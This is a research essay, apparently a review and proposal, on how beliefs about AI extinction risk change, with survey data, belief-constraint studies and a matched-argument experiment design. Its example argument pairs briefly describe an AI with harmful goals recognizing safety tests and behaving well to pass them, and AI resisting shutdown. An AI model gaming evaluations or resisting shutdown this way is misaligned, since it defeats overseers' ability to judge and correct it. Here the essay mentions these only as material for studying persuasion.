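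The post was most accurate in its warning about polarization. The two parties' opinions, which had been nearly the same, began to diverge about two years later. On extinction from AI, the gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives were as concerned in 2026 as in 2023. The writer had feared a repeat of the climate debate, in which, by the post's account, half of the public became more skeptical as the evidence grew stronger. Conservative Republicans did become less concerned about AI in daily life, which is closer to that pattern.

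The prediction about scares did less well. Overall concern about extinction fell in the year and a half after Bing Chat, and liberals' concern rose before the Hugging Face attack. The post gave no dates or numbers, so its prediction could still hold for larger scares. Scares can also contribute to arguments, so it is wrong to treat the two as opposites. The post mentions that the AI researcher Gary Marcus became more concerned because Microsoft and OpenAI had released their systems so hastily and pushed Google to do the same. Such haste is a reason to doubt developers' safeguards, and any careful version of the AI risk argument would include it.

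The writer blamed polarization on motivated reasoning and the social rewards of agreeing with friends, and advised people worried about AI to be humble, patient and respectful. Velez and Liu's experiments support part of this advice, since insults hardened people's positions and civil arguments did not. The writer wrote as if the main danger were that advocates would alienate the public, but even advocates who follow the advice perfectly can't stop politicians from taking sides. By 2026 the president was calling their warnings a hoax.

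## Do smaller beliefs have to change first?

Pollsters mostly ask about the conclusion of the AI risk argument and rarely about its premises, so polls can't show what else newly worried people had come to believe. Some of them may have had to believe something else first, such as that human-level AI will be built.

The strong form of the claim is that nobody makes a large change of belief without first making smaller ones. The weak form is only that smaller changes make a large one more likely. The "smaller" beliefs have smaller implications, but they may have to change just as much. Lecky's history of witchcraft and Gates's interviews with AI researchers both suggest that some version of the claim is true.

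### A conversion in three steps

Suppose a skeptic sees a 50% chance that developers will build AI capable of overpowering people, a 10% chance that such AI would have goals incompatible with human survival, and a 20% chance that safeguards would then fail. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so she can multiply them to get her p(doom):

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%

Over several years she changes her mind about each premise in turn.

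| What she changes her mind about | Old probability | New probability | p(doom) afterward | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether developers will build it | 50% | 90% | 1.8% | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Whether it would have dangerous goals | 10% | 50% | 9% | 7.2 | 1.69 |
| Whether safeguards would fail | 20% | 80% | 36% | 27 | 1.74 |

Her friends would probably notice only the last step, which accounts for 27 of the 35 points. In log-odds, though, that step was barely larger than the one before. If she had changed these beliefs in the opposite order, her p(doom) would have gone from 1% to 4%, then 20%, then 36%. Becoming more confident that developers will build such AI adds 0.8 points if it comes first and 16 points if it comes last.

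Bengio's change of mind may have been similar. In 2019 he already took seriously the problem of giving AI the right values, so ChatGPT may have alarmed him partly because Russell's arguments had already partly persuaded him.

A person must already accept the other premises for a change in one to raise p(doom) sharply, but they need not have come to accept them recently. Someone who gives the first two premises 90% each and the failure of safeguards 2% has a p(doom) of 1.6%. If one discovery raises the last figure to 80%, p(doom) rises to 65% without any smaller belief changing first. A single event can also change several premises at once, as the Hugging Face attack could for someone who doubted both that AI would pursue unintended goals and that safeguards would fail.

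People can also accept the conclusion before the premises. Suppose the skeptic trusts Hinton so much that his warning alone raises her probability for the conclusion from 1% to 36%. A conclusion can't be more probable than any premise it requires, so to be consistent she must now give each premise at least 36%. Her smaller beliefs still have to change, but they can change afterward. Readers of Scott Alexander's essay, who raised their answers to several questions at once, may have reasoned from the conclusion to the premises in this way.

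The strong claim is right only in that changing one's view of a single premise has a limited effect on p(doom). Even if the skeptic became certain that advanced AI would have dangerous goals, her p(doom) would rise only to 10% if she kept her original views about the other two premises. A text that makes an excellent case for one premise may therefore seem to have failed if the experimenter measures only p(doom).

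### Constraint and central beliefs

All this assumes that people recalculate the conclusion whenever they change their mind about a premise. Political scientists have been skeptical of this since Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) described the links between a person's opinions as constraint. Static constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts another, and dynamic constraint is how far a change in one opinion makes the person change another. Converse thought ordinary voters had little of either.

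A group can have static constraint without dynamic constraint. If people take their views on both gun control and taxes from their party, their views on one predict their views on the other, but there is no reason to expect an article that changes their minds about guns to change their views on taxes. The correlation Gates found between expecting human-level AI and accepting the arguments is also static, so it doesn't show that persuading a researcher to expect human-level AI would make them worry about it.

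The psychologist Milton Rokeach argued in the 1960s that some beliefs are more central than others, meaning that more of a person's other beliefs depend on them. Central beliefs are harder to change, but changing one should affect more of the person's other beliefs. A person's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive may be fairly peripheral, while their trust in scientists or their view of themselves as someone who builds useful technology may be central.

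Later researchers have tried to measure centrality by treating beliefs as a network. Brandt and Sleegers (2021), in *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, proposed that attitudes causally influence one another and also respond to outside events. Brandt, Sibley and Osborne (2019), in *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?*, used seven waves of a representative survey in New Zealand and found that feelings about political groups and labels were more central than positions on issues. A belief can have many connections without causing the beliefs around it, so this finding doesn't prove that changing someone's loyalties would change their opinions. But it fits the prior-attitudes account, and if beliefs about AI work the same way, evidence for a single premise may not do much to change other beliefs.

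### Changing one opinion and checking the others

To test dynamic constraint, researchers have to change one opinion and see whether others change too. Coppock and Green did this in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2022) with the newspaper experiment in which Rand Paul's article raised support for a flat tax. Other participants read articles against rail subsidies, government-run health care for veterans or the regulation of Wall Street, and a control group read nothing. Everyone answered questions on all four subjects. Since all the articles criticized government waste or interference, a reader who accepted one might have become more skeptical of government in general.

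| Sample | People | Effect on the article's own subject, in standard deviations | Effect on the other three subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 3,001 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Congressional staff, journalists and other elites | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Online survey panel | 2,524 | 0.245 | −0.02 |

Of 144 tests for effects on other subjects, nine were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. The published paper reported an average effect on other subjects of 1.4% of the effect on the article's own subject. A later *Errata* corrected this to −1.7%, with a margin of error from −8% to 6%, but both estimates are close to zero.

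The average correlation between opinions on different subjects was 0.22 among the elites, 0.06 among the online workers and zero in the panel. Yet when the elites changed one opinion, the change did not spread to their others either. Politically expert people evidently hold consistent views for some reason other than working out the consequences each time they change their mind.

In another experiment, Coppock and Green asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. When the question specified employers with "deeply held religious convictions", agreement was more than 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale. The people asked about religious employers were no more willing than the others to excuse local officials who object on religious grounds to issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples, and in the larger of two versions of the experiment they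 were about four percentage points less willing. But the two groups had answered questions about different employers. A person can think that religious employers deserve an exemption without having changed any opinion, so there may have been no change in belief that could affect views about officials.

They also repeated an experiment in which Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White showed people a graph of American income inequality. Stretching the vertical axis made the same increase look dramatic and raised the share of people who believed inequality had risen by 26 percentage points in the original experiment and 23 in the repetition. People's views on whether the economic system is fair did not change significantly.

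This result is not decisive. Only about a quarter of people changed their answer about inequality. If each of them had then shifted by 0.3 standard deviations on fairness, the group average would have moved by about 0.07, which is what Coppock and Green found in the repetition. The experiment was too small to distinguish a shift that small from no effect.

These results may also apply less well to AI risk because the opinions studied were only loosely connected. The claim that rail subsidies are wasteful is not a premise in the case for deregulating banks, and a person can believe that inequality has risen and still think the rich earned their money. Participants who didn't change their other opinions weren't necessarily being inconsistent. The premises of the AI risk argument are more tightly connected to its conclusion, so a change in someone's belief in one premise should affect their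 belief in the conclusion more, unless they give another premise a very low probability.

### When someone points out the connection

People became more consistent when Coppock and Green pointed out contradictions in their views. Between a quarter and a third of participants had views on education spending that clashed with their general view of government, most often because they wanted smaller government but more money for education. Coppock and Green told a random half of these participants about the contradiction. Those who favored smaller government then wanted less spending on five other programs, such as Medicare and defense, by about 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. Coppock and Green suggest that politicians are more consistent than voters because party leaders and commentators are always pointing out politicians' contradictions.

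A vaguer hint did not have this effect. In an experiment reported in Keskintürk's *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* (2025), 2,414 people saw information about inequality, information about social mobility, or neither. Some also read that experts think the two may be linked. The information changed beliefs about its own subject but had no significant effect on beliefs about the other. This was true even with the hint, although the differences were then in the expected direction but very imprecise. Most participants thought their answers were already consistent. Keskintürk also says that researchers who look for dynamic constraint and don't find it usually leave the results unpublished, so the published evidence may make it look more common than it is.

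Consistency can also come from social pressure. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Groenendyk et al., 2023) found that people gave more ideologically consistent answers when first reminded what liberals and conservatives are supposed to think. Many people with inconsistent views knew they were inconsistent. The climate of opinion may therefore determine which beliefs people feel obliged to reconcile. On a forum where everyone compares p(doom), someone who expects superintelligence in five years but sees no danger will have to explain why, while most members of the public will never be asked.

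The best evidence that a change in one attitude spreads to others comes from Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. In two experiments, each with about 3,000 Americans, they measured how attitudes were connected and used the resulting network to predict which would change. They then tried to change people's attitudes on terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes changed too, and those closest to the targeted attitude in the network typically changed most.

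This needn't contradict Coppock and Green. A change in one opinion may spread to closely related opinions but not to those that only a political theorist would connect with it. According to the Niskanen Center's *How we connect our political beliefs*, an interview with Brandt, the connections in a particular person's mind can differ from the pattern in society, and these personal connections predict changes of opinion better. One person may closely connect human-level AI with cures for cancer and another with losing control, so evidence that it will arrive soon could make only the second more worried.

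### Earlier dates, the same risk

The surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues offer a rough test of whether expecting AI sooner makes people more worried about it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares their two most recent published surveys, conducted in 2022 and October 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. "Human-level AI" here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

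| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of being possible | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, median | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, average | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome because people can't control AI, median | 10% | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI, median | 5% | 5% |
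| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI, average | 14% | 9% |

The expected date moved 13 years closer, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. But no median estimate of the danger changed, and one average fell. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016.

A perfectly consistent researcher could have given these answers, mainly because of how Grace and colleagues worded the questions. They told respondents to assume, when answering the question about an extremely bad outcome, that human-level AI will exist at some point. They set no deadline in the two extinction questions. Someone who goes from 90% to 95% sure that human-level AI will eventually come should raise a 5% estimate of extinction risk only to about 5.3%. An earlier date would matter more if it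 left people less time to prepare.

Another possibility is that researchers still doubted other premises. In both years, the median researcher saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at everything within two years of reaching human level. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked how likely advanced AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power. They had not asked this in 2022, so it isn't clear whether that belief had changed.

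Rounding may have hidden a small rise. People tend to choose numbers such as 5% and 10%, so someone whose real estimate went from 4% to 6% might say 5% both times. The averages are less sensitive to this, but only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, so that comparison could have missed a rise of nearly four points. But rounding is a poor explanation for the answers about an extremely bad outcome, because the share of researchers who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The average probability of an extremely good outcome also fell.

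It is also possible that many researchers don't connect the two beliefs. The surveys can't establish this, because they sampled different people and the second included four more publication venues. In 2023, researchers from the original two venues gave similar answers to the rest, so the new venues probably don't explain the result. One comparison suggests some connection. Researchers who were undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than the others, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% among those from North America and Europe. But these groups could differ in many other ways.

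Experts do connect speed and danger when asked about both together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But asking about two scenarios side by side encourages people to consider the connection, much as Coppock and Green did by pointing out contradictions. The rapid scenario also described far more capable AI, not just an earlier date.

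Even a real connection of this size could be hard to see in Grace's surveys. Suppose that an expert who accepts those figures raises the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 30% and expects slow progress otherwise:

before: 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.8%

after: 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2% = 4.4%

The expert's estimate has risen by more than half, but by only 1.6 points. A question that invites round numbers could easily miss it.

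### How firm are the dates?

The 13-year shift may exaggerate how much researchers changed their minds. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the date was 2116, about 70 years later than the date for tasks, although the two events seem nearly the same. Different people answered the two questions, but the dates clearly depend on the wording. The date for occupations also moved 48 years closer, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

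Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Researchers they contacted for the first time gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. People who had also taken part in 2016 apparently moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076. Forecasts can evidently shift by more than a decade in either direction.

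The 2023 survey also gives a reason to doubt the strong claim. Of the 32 tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about in both years, researchers in 2023 expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date moved only one year closer. The larger belief about human-level AI changed much more than the smaller beliefs that might seem to lead up to it. Researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates had less room to move. They may also have used ChatGPT and revised their general view of AI without reconsidering each task.

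Grace ran a newer survey in 2024 that might show whether estimates of the danger have since caught up. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they were still unpublished in March 2026, according to Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market on what the median will be.

Asking the same people twice would be more informative than surveying another new sample. When the Forecasting Research Institute did this with experts and superforecasters over nine months, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier rating of AI's importance on a ten-level scale. Of the rest, 15% raised their rating and 11% lowered it. The comparison did not include a question about catastrophe, so we can't tell whether the people who sharply raised their expectations of AI also became more afraid of it.

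## A study that could tell the accounts apart

The main studies of how people respond to AI risk arguments differ in almost every respect, but they share one gap.

| Study and audience | What the researchers varied | Quality varied on its own? | Prior attitudes measured? | Same people asked again later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, blog readers | Four essays and a placebo | No | For half of them | Yes, after a month |
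| Gates, 97 AI researchers | Nothing | No | Partly, during the interview | Yes, after five to six months |
| Schiff and Schiff, 7,300 legislative offices | Story, expert information or neither | No | No | No |
| Hatz and colleagues, about 500 local officials a year | Nothing | No | No | No, different people |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 22 forecasters | Nothing | No | Yes | Not after the project ended |
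| Grace and Young, about 570 Americans | Ten arguments and a dummy | Partly | Yes | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi, 10,800 people | Headlines on different subjects | No | Used a control group instead | No |
| Field, 111 AI experts | Three warnings and a neutral article | No | Yes | No |
| Kestin and Soares, 89 people at a lecture | Nothing | No | Yes | No |

None of these studies compared a sound AI risk argument with a flawed version of the same argument. Grace and Young came closest, but their dummy argument was about music, so readers may have responded to its subject rather than its quality. Without a matched comparison, researchers can't tell whether people who changed their minds after reading a text were persuaded by its reasons. If nobody changed their mind, researchers can't tell whether readers ignored a good argument or correctly rejected a poor one.

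### Good and bad arguments about politics

Psychologists have come closer to the right comparison on other subjects. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. Each person then rated the quality of one 75-word argument about each claim. Some arguments gave good evidence, some relied on a famous person's endorsement, and others contradicted themselves with a point for the opposite side in the middle.

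People rated the good arguments highest and the appeals to authority lowest. They also gave higher ratings to arguments they agreed with. In an earlier version of the experiment, agreement affected ratings about 2.5 times as much as quality did. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a ratio of about three in a later series. Some of the self-contradictory arguments in that series had a left-wing and a right-wing version, which used essentially the same sentences in a different order and reached opposite conclusions. People preferred the version that matched their own politics.

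According to *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, these ratios compare the largest effect of belief with the largest effect of quality. They therefore don't show that prior attitudes are three times as important as argument quality in general. Belief ranged from "extremely false" to "extremely true", but the bad arguments could have been much worse. If the experimenters had used gibberish, quality would have looked more important. An experiment can more usefully measure whether quality still matters to people who dislike the conclusion.

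People's preference for arguments they agree with may not be motivated either. Singmann (2025) suggests that an argument people agree with reminds them of other things they know in its favor, and that they count this knowledge as part of the argument. Asking people to restate the argument in their own words would show whether they had added premises.

Deans-Browne and colleagues also measured ratings rather than changes of belief, and their good and bad arguments often had different content. A study of AI risk should measure changes of belief and match the content of its good and bad arguments more closely.

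### Matched pairs

The study would be based on pairs of short texts that reach the same conclusion and differ in one sentence. Here is one pair arguing for AI risk and one arguing against it.

| | For AI risk | Against AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, the same in both versions | Developers test AI systems before releasing them. | People worry that AI systems will resist shutdown. |
| Sound version | A system with harmful goals could recognize a test and behave as well as a safe system. | Developers can look for this behavior in weaker systems and correct it before they build stronger ones. |
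| Flawed version | A system with harmful goals could run on the same computers and use as much electricity as a safe system. | Novelists imagined this behavior in fictional systems long before developers built real ones. |
| Conclusion, the same in both versions | Good test results are therefore weak evidence of safety, so people could release a system that later escapes their control. | People are therefore less likely to lose control of a powerful system. |

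The flawed sentences are true, but they don't support the conclusions. If a harmful system can recognize tests, it will pass them about as often as a safe one, so developers learn little from a pass. The amount of electricity the system uses doesn't change that. Developers' ability to correct some cases of resistance to shutdown is a reason for hope, unlike the date of a novel, though a worried reader could still doubt that they will find and correct every case.

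The study needs arguments in both directions to separate biased skeptics from demanding readers who find most arguments weak.

The flawed version should support neither the conclusion nor its opposite. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) found that "weak" arguments in earlier persuasion experiments sometimes described undesirable consequences, and so worked as counterarguments. To check for this, the experiment proposed here would have some participants read only the opening and the conclusion. If the flawed version persuades people less than the shortened version does, its argument is reducing agreement rather than just failing to increase it.

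The two versions must also match in tone. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that people were worse at spotting fallacies in arguments that language models had rewritten to be more emotional, although they found those arguments only slightly more convincing. If the flawed version were more frightening than the sound one, it could therefore be as persuasive because of its tone rather than readers' prior attitudes.

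Other pairs would differ in whether one premise is true. Readers who have no way of knowing that a premise is false aren't biased for believing it, so everyone could first read the same sheet of facts, such as the published results of several shutdown tests. The sound version would report one of these results correctly, and the flawed version would misreport it. Since the sheet itself may change readers' p(doom), these pairs are better for testing whether people notice errors than for testing persuasion. The sheet would also show every participant the correct figure.

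Before the experiment, 20 people worried about AI risk and 20 skeptics, all familiar with the subject, would pick the sounder version in each pair without knowing which one the researchers considered sound. A pair would qualify only if at least 16 people in each camp agreed with the researchers. A camp that was guessing would reach 16 about 0.6% of the time. Using raters from both camps would avoid a weakness in the series that Hedrih describes, where the 49 people who checked the political arguments were mostly Democrats.

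The study would need perhaps ten pairs in each direction. With only one or two, the result might depend on some accident of wording.

### What to ask first, and what to vary

Participants would first give their p(doom) and a probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, including the prerequisite that human-level AI will be built. The order of questions may not affect ratings much, since the experiments Hedrih reports had similar results whether people stated their beliefs before or after judging the arguments.

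Field's nine statements are a useful starting point, but some combine more than one belief. For example, 42% of his experts agreed that human-level AI "is too far away to be worth worrying about". An expert could disagree because she expects human-level AI soon, or because she thinks people should prepare for distant dangers. Separate questions about the date and the need to prepare would distinguish these views.

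Researchers should also ask what people want to be true. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, found that Americans interpreted a table of numbers more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after allowing for what they already believed. To test for a similar effect with AI, researchers could ask participants whether they would be relieved to learn that the danger was small, whether their jobs depend on AI, and how much they trust AI safety researchers and technology executives.

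Each participant would then read one text. Chance would decide four things:

- whether the text argues for or against AI risk
- whether it is the sound or the flawed version
- whether it carries the name of an AI safety researcher or a technology executive
- whether participants first read that many Americans are worried or that few are

The study would change only the name attached to the text, following the approach of *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, in which some people thought the replies came from a human. Researchers would need to tell participants afterward that neither named person wrote the text.

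Researchers can vary the statement about other Americans without deceiving anyone, because polls from 2026 support both versions. One group could read that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity, and the other that only 27% of voters think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct. Figures for the participant's own party or profession would be a stronger test, if researchers can find two true figures that give such different impressions.

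If the name or the majority on its own affected how readily people accept a text, that would not refute the argument-quality account. It matters more whether people still accept sound texts more readily than flawed ones when the name or the majority is unwelcome to them.

### Scoring the answers

After reading, participants would again estimate p(doom) and the probability of each premise, and the researchers would calculate how much each estimate had changed, in log-odds. A month later, the researchers would ask everyone the same questions.

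Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers could treat anything below 0.1% as 0.1% and anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. Someone who goes from 0% to 1% would then rise by 2.3 in log-odds, but by 4.6 if the lower limit were 0.01%. A few such people could change the average, so the researchers should fix the limits in advance and also report changes in percentage points.

The researchers should also choose their statistical model in advance. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) includes one analysis which suggested that people with stronger beliefs about an argument were better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and another analysis of the same data which did not.

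Participants could then judge eight more arguments, two of each kind, as sound or flawed. This has to come after the second estimate of p(doom), because reading eight arguments would obscure the effect of the first. Suppose worried participants give these answers:

| Type of argument | Share who call it sound |
|---|---|
| Sound, for AI risk | 80% |
| Flawed, for AI risk | 60% |
| Sound, against AI risk | 50% |
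| Flawed, against AI risk | 30% |

They accept sound arguments more often than flawed ones by 20 percentage points in each direction, so they notice quality. They also accept arguments for their own side more often by 30 points. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, developed a way to score this kind of bias in judgments of political facts. It uses a standard measure of how well people tell true from false:

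*d′* = *z*(share of true items accepted) − *z*(share of false items accepted)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a *d′* of zero means that people do no better than chance. Stolp and colleagues calculate it separately for items whose correct answers suit the left and the right, and treat the difference as bias. The same method works for sound and flawed arguments:

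correct answer suits the worried: *z*(80%) − *z*(30%) = 1.37

correct answer suits skeptics: *z*(50%) − *z*(60%) = −0.25

The difference, 1.62, is large. The table shows that worried people can recognize a sound argument against their position despite the negative score. The score is negative because they accept more flawed arguments for their own side than sound arguments against it. Researchers should therefore also calculate *d′* separately for each direction, which gives 0.59 for arguments supporting AI risk and 0.52 for arguments against it.

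### What would count against each account

| Measurement | Argument-quality account | Prior-attitudes account |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds after one text | Sound texts move both camps further than flawed texts do | Sound and flawed texts have about the same effect |
| Unwelcome name or majority | The difference between sound and flawed texts remains | The difference shrinks or disappears |
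| Judging eight arguments | People are about equally accurate whichever side the correct answer suits | People are much more accurate when it suits their own side |
| One month later | Sound texts keep more of their effect | Effects fade at similar rates, or follow the views of friends and colleagues |

If raters in both camps could tell the sound texts from the flawed ones, but the sound texts were no more persuasive, that would be strong evidence against the argument-quality account. The researchers could declare in advance that an advantage below 0.05 in log-odds, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.05, is too small to matter. The result would count only if the texts changed some people's minds, because if nobody responded to any of them, they may have been too short.

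The prior-attitudes account would fail if sound arguments on both sides persuaded worried people and skeptics about equally, the flawed versions persuaded them no more than the bare assertion did, and the name and the majority had little effect.

The results could also fall between these extremes. People who dislike a conclusion may examine the argument for it closely, while people who like it may accept whatever they read. Opponents would then respond differently to sound and flawed texts, while supporters would respond similarly to both. This would be evidence of bias among the supporters, even though the opponents would be harder to persuade overall.

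### How many people?

The number of participants depends mainly on how much people's answers change for reasons unrelated to the text. Assume that changes in p(doom) have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a study needs this many people in each:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as power. For a difference of 2 points:

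*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 4 ≈ 880

A study with 45 people per group, roughly the number who read each text in the AI Impacts poll, would reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. The real arguments in that poll raised estimates by 1.3 points on average, according to Grace. Reliably detecting a difference that small between two texts would take about 2,100 people per group.

Two percentage points is a modest effect. It corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for someone who starts at 11% and 1.1 for someone who starts at 24%.

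The standard deviation of 15 is a guess, and a pilot should check it. In the AI Impacts poll, 65% of people did not change their answer. If the same happened here, a standard deviation of 15 would mean that those who did change typically moved by about 25 points, so 15 may be too high. With a standard deviation of 10, the study would need about 390 people per group to detect a 2-point difference.

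Because each feature of the text is randomized separately, every participant helps to measure the effect of every feature. About 1,760 people would be enough to compare all the sound texts with all the flawed ones. Testing whether the advantage of sound texts is 2 points smaller under an unwelcome name would take about 7,060, four times as many, because it means comparing two differences, each of them uncertain. Many of the predictions in the table are of this second kind, so a study that could only compare sound with flawed texts would miss most of what separates the accounts.

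The follow-up requires still more people. About 65% of Alexander's participants returned after a month, so researchers would have to recruit about 10,900 people to keep 7,060, plus a group to read the bare assertions. This would be expensive but possible, since Hoes and Gilardi had about as many participants in their three experiments combined.

The main analysis would use log-odds, to which the same formula applies. If changes on that scale had a standard deviation of 1, a study of 7,060 people that found no advantage for sound texts could rule out an advantage larger than about 0.05.

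### Which belief first?

The main experiment can't show whether smaller beliefs have to change before larger ones. Testing this requires a separate experiment on people who doubt that developers will ever build human-level AI.

Half of them would first read evidence that developers will build it and then an argument that it would be dangerous. The other half would read the same texts in the opposite order. Everyone would estimate p(doom) at the start and after each text.

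Suppose participants initially think there is a 20% chance that human-level AI will be built and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, so their p(doom) is 1%. The first text would raise the first estimate from 20% to 60%, and the second text would raise the second estimate from 5% to 20% among readers who take it seriously.

| Order | At the start | After one text | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that AI will be built, then danger | 1% | 3% | 12% |
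| Danger first, taken seriously | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Danger first, mostly dismissed | 1% | 1.6% | 4.8% |

A consistent reader ends at 12% whichever text comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In the last row, readers doubt that anyone will build such AI, so they give little thought to how it would behave. The text on danger therefore raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if such AI is built, only from 5% to 8%. They read the evidence that it will be built afterwards, too late for it to make them consider the text on danger more carefully.

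If people who read about danger first end with a much lower p(doom) than the others, changing the prerequisite belief first helps. If both groups end with the same estimate, the belief still limits p(doom) but can change after people read about danger. Researchers should also ask directly how likely a catastrophe would be if human-level AI existed. A difference between 8% and 20% on that question would show that readers had dismissed the argument about danger.

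The group that reads about danger last might score higher at the end only because they read the warning most recently. The follow-up a month later would also help check this, since by then neither text would be recent. Two more groups, each reading a different one of the texts along with an unrelated one, would show whether each text has an effect on its own.

An experiment with about 70 people per group could detect the 7.2-point gap in this example. But people seldom abandon a belief after reading a page. If only a quarter of participants responded as the example assumes, the average gap would be 1.8 points and the experiment would need about 1,090 people per group. Answering each person's doubts about human-level AI in conversation might change more minds, which would allow a smaller experiment.

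### When the raters disagree about quality

The most serious difficulty is the lack of an agreed standard of argument quality. Persuasion researchers have often relied on pretests, as in the exam experiments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) recounts Daniel O'Keefe's objection that this method is circular. If "strong" arguments fail to persuade attentive readers, the experimenter can always say they weren't strong.

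*Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* (Hahn, 2020) proposes judging an argument by its likelihood ratio instead. This explains why the same form of argument can be good or bad. After fifty careful trials, "Nobody has found side effects" is a good reason to think a drug is safe, but if nobody has run any trials, it is no reason at all.

The matched pairs apply this standard, because the flawed sentence is equally likely to be true whether the conclusion is true or false. The raters check the researchers' judgment but do not define quality. There is some evidence that untrained people notice flaws of this kind. In *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences*, 196 people judged 30 claims backed by arguments that the experimenters had altered to break one of nine rules of good reasoning. For seven of the nine rules, people were less likely to accept the claim when the argument broke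 the rule.

Hahn's standard won't settle every dispute about AI, because people can disagree about the probabilities. One argument, for example, is that fears about the Y2K computer bug proved exaggerated, so warnings about AI deserve less weight. A skeptic may consider it sound, but a worried rater may reply that little went wrong in 2000 because engineers heeded the warnings and fixed the software. This argument would probably fail the test of agreement between the camps, as would many of the arguments people most want to know about.

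The flaws in the remaining pairs will be fairly obvious. Readers may respond to quality in those cases and still rely on prior attitudes when Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree. Researchers could include some disputed pairs as a separate set and test whether the "sound" version's advantage shrinks as raters agree less. For those pairs, each camp should write the best version of its own argument, so that neither can complain that its opponents presented it badly.

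It would also help if the two camps ran the study together and wrote down beforehand which results would change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* quotes some scholars who learned from such projects under which conditions their own theory held and under which their opponent's did. A similar finding may be the most realistic outcome here.

### When participants guess the purpose

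Matched pairs would control for much of the social pressure that Kestin and Soares acknowledge in their survey. Both versions argue for the same conclusion, so people who want to please the researchers should change their estimates by the same amount after reading either one. This works only if participants see a single version before giving their second estimate, because anyone who saw both could guess that they were supposed to prefer the better one.

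The researchers could also test whether participants' wish to please affects their answers, by telling one random group that the researchers expect estimates to rise and another that they expect estimates to fall. If the two groups give similar answers, the wish to please probably has little effect. The follow-up should look like an unrelated survey, with the AI questions placed among others about pandemics, climate change and war. Participants would have to agree at the start to take part in later surveys, and learn the purpose at the end.

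### Too few researchers and officials

Random assignment works well with the general public, but there may not be enough AI researchers or officials for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, of whom 87 continued past the reading. A study that split 87 people into two groups could detect a difference as small as about 9 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take 1,760 experts, and at Field's response rate a study would have to email about 22,000 to get that many. Officials are somewhat easier to reach. The 2023 survey by Hatz and colleagues got answers from 504, and a study that split that many in half could detect a difference as small as 3.7 points.

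A small study can detect smaller differences if each person judges several arguments. Suppose 100 AI researchers each rate four sound and four flawed arguments on a six-point scale, and that a person's ratings of similar arguments vary with a standard deviation of one point. Comparing each person's ratings of the two kinds of argument could detect an average difference as small as about 0.2 points. If each researcher rated only one argument, the smallest detectable difference would be almost three times as large. With 28 people, the number in Gates's pilot on reading materials, having each person rate all eight arguments could detect a difference of about 0.4 points.

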